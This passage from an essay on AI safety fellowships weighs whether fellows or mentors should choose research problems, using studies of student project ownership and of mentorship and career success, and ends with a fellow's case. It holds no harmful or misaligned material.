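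Working under a mentor can also lead to new directions. One winter mentor said the biggest impact of their mentoring was "the whole line of steering vectors", which came out of an earlier MATS cohort. Steering vectors are adjustments to a model's internal activity that change how it behaves. The mentor doesn't say whose idea this was, so a fellow may have chosen the direction well or may have carried out a mentor's idea.

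### Ownership in laboratory courses

*The Project Ownership Survey* (Hanauer and Dolan, 2014) was designed to measure science students' ownership directly, using 18 statements about a student's project and 30 items about the emotions it produced. Students' answers were highly consistent across items, with a coefficient alpha of 0.92 (the maximum is 1). The scores also distinguished students in research-based laboratory courses from those in traditional ones, where the instructor normally knows the answer in advance.

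Corwin, Runyon and colleagues (2018) used a 16-item version with 836 undergraduates. Their study comes close to testing early choice because it includes two kinds of course from the same program at the University of Texas at Austin. Students design and carry out their own inquiries in the first semester, then work on projects connected to a faculty member's research in the second and third. The researchers compared both kinds with research courses at other institutions. In the ownership columns below, a score of 0 is roughly average for the students.

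| Course | Students | Intellectual ownership | Emotional ownership | Change in intention to pursue a research career (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students design their own inquiry | 147 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Project linked to faculty research | 280 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +1.05 |
| Research courses elsewhere | 241 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.00 |

Students who designed their own inquiries felt about as much ownership as those who joined a professor's line of research. Across the whole sample, the strongest predictor of ownership was iteration, meaning time to fix mistakes, repeat work and collect more data. If the same is true of fellows, a program could make them feel like owners by giving them time to redo an experiment, no matter who proposed the experiment.

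But the survey measures a feeling, by asking students to rate statements such as "The research question I worked on was important to me". Ruth could have agreed with that in week three. The result therefore doesn't mean the two groups had equal authority, or that they learned equally well to choose problems.

The comparison also has problems. Only about 40% of the students Corwin and colleagues invited completed the study. The faculty-linked courses come later and can last longer, so their students had more practice and had decided to continue. A fellow who has given up a job to work full time on AI safety probably feels differently about a project than an undergraduate taking a course does.

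### Leaving the mentor's topic

Studies of scientific careers measure achievement instead of feelings. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. It matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who had similar records but never won one, and compared the later careers of the two groups' students.

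Students of future prizewinners were about twice as likely to win prizes themselves. The finding more relevant to early choice is that protégés who studied topics unlike their mentor's were more likely to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become "superstars". Protégés who wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor were also more likely to do so. According to the paper's text, the odds of a prize were less than a quarter as high for protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentor as for those who wrote none with them. The regression coefficients imply an even bigger difference.

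Fellows have several reasons not to leave their mentor's agenda as soon as possible.

The matching makes the two groups of mentors comparable, but not the students who stayed on their mentor's topic and those who left it. Talented or confident students may be more likely to leave, and successful scientists find it easier to get money for their own ideas. The share of papers written with the mentor also falls automatically as a career gets longer. A student who writes four papers with a mentor and then quits research has a share of 100%, while one who goes on to write 96 more without the mentor has a share of 4% and many more chances to win a prize. Ma and colleagues control for citations and number of coauthors, which probably removes only part of this problem.

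Timing matters even more for fellowships. A scientist could spend five years on an advisor's topic, leave it at 30, and still look very independent by the end of a career. The study therefore supports leaving the mentor's topic eventually, but is compatible with a mentor choosing the first project. The protégés it studied had also completed PhDs, so they had years to learn a field before working independently.

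For about ten years after graduation, students of future prizewinners had weaker records than the comparison group, with 28 citations a year against 37, then overtook it. That comparison is about mentors rather than topics, but it suggests that a one-year follow-up could rank two ways of training researchers in the wrong order. Ma and colleagues also cite an older study in which 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named people with careers essentially identical to their own as their most successful protégés. If fellowship mentors do the same, their endorsements will favor fellows who follow their path.

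Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical fields, who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors contributed more to trainees' success than graduate mentors did. This is mildly reassuring for fellows whose first mentor makes all the decisions, since a later mentor may matter more. But everyone in the sample had reached a postdoc, so the study leaves out anyone whose first project put them off research.

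### What AI assistants change

AI research assistants probably make the ability to choose problems more valuable, and they reduce the time lost to some bad choices. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. When there are more ideas than anyone can test, somebody has to decide which ones to test. A fellow who leaves that decision to an assistant gets no more practice at choosing than one who leaves it to a mentor. But many AI safety experiments run entirely on computers, and an assistant that writes the code in an afternoon could let a fellow discover in two days what used to take two weeks. Early choice becomes less risky when fellows can discard a bad idea that fast, provided they or their mentor can tell whether the assistant ran the test properly.

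### Which approach suits which fellow

The case for letting the mentor choose the problem looks stronger when the fellow is doing their first research project, especially if it takes weeks to find out that an idea is bad. This is often true of theoretical work and studies that depend on interviews or slow data collection. The case also looks stronger when the fellow urgently needs a paper, when the mentor has only an hour a week and knows one area very well, or when the program ends after ten weeks with no extension. Even then, the mentor should explain why they chose this question over the alternatives, and the fellow should be able to reopen the decision if the early results are bad.

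Early choice seems to help fellows more when they have already finished a research project or two, because they can usually tell a bad question from a bad experiment. It also suits fellows who know things their mentor doesn't, and projects that fellows can test in days. It needs a mentor who stays involved after giving up the decision, and a program that won't send a fellow home over one failed project. If one failure could end the fellowship, even fellows who are free to choose have a strong incentive to pick something safe.

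Many fellows are somewhere in between, and a program can give them both approaches in sequence. A fellow could start on the mentor's question. In the first week, the fellow and mentor could agree on when to decide whether to continue, what result would count against continuing, and who decides, which should be the fellow. In a six-month extension, the fellow could choose the second question.

It was reasonable for Ruth to start with her mentor's question. By week five she had a dull result, a specific idea about why it was dull, and half the program left, so the case for letting her choose was much stronger than in June. Her mentor had a fair objection to the question she proposed, since another fellow was already working on it, but he could have asked her for a different one.
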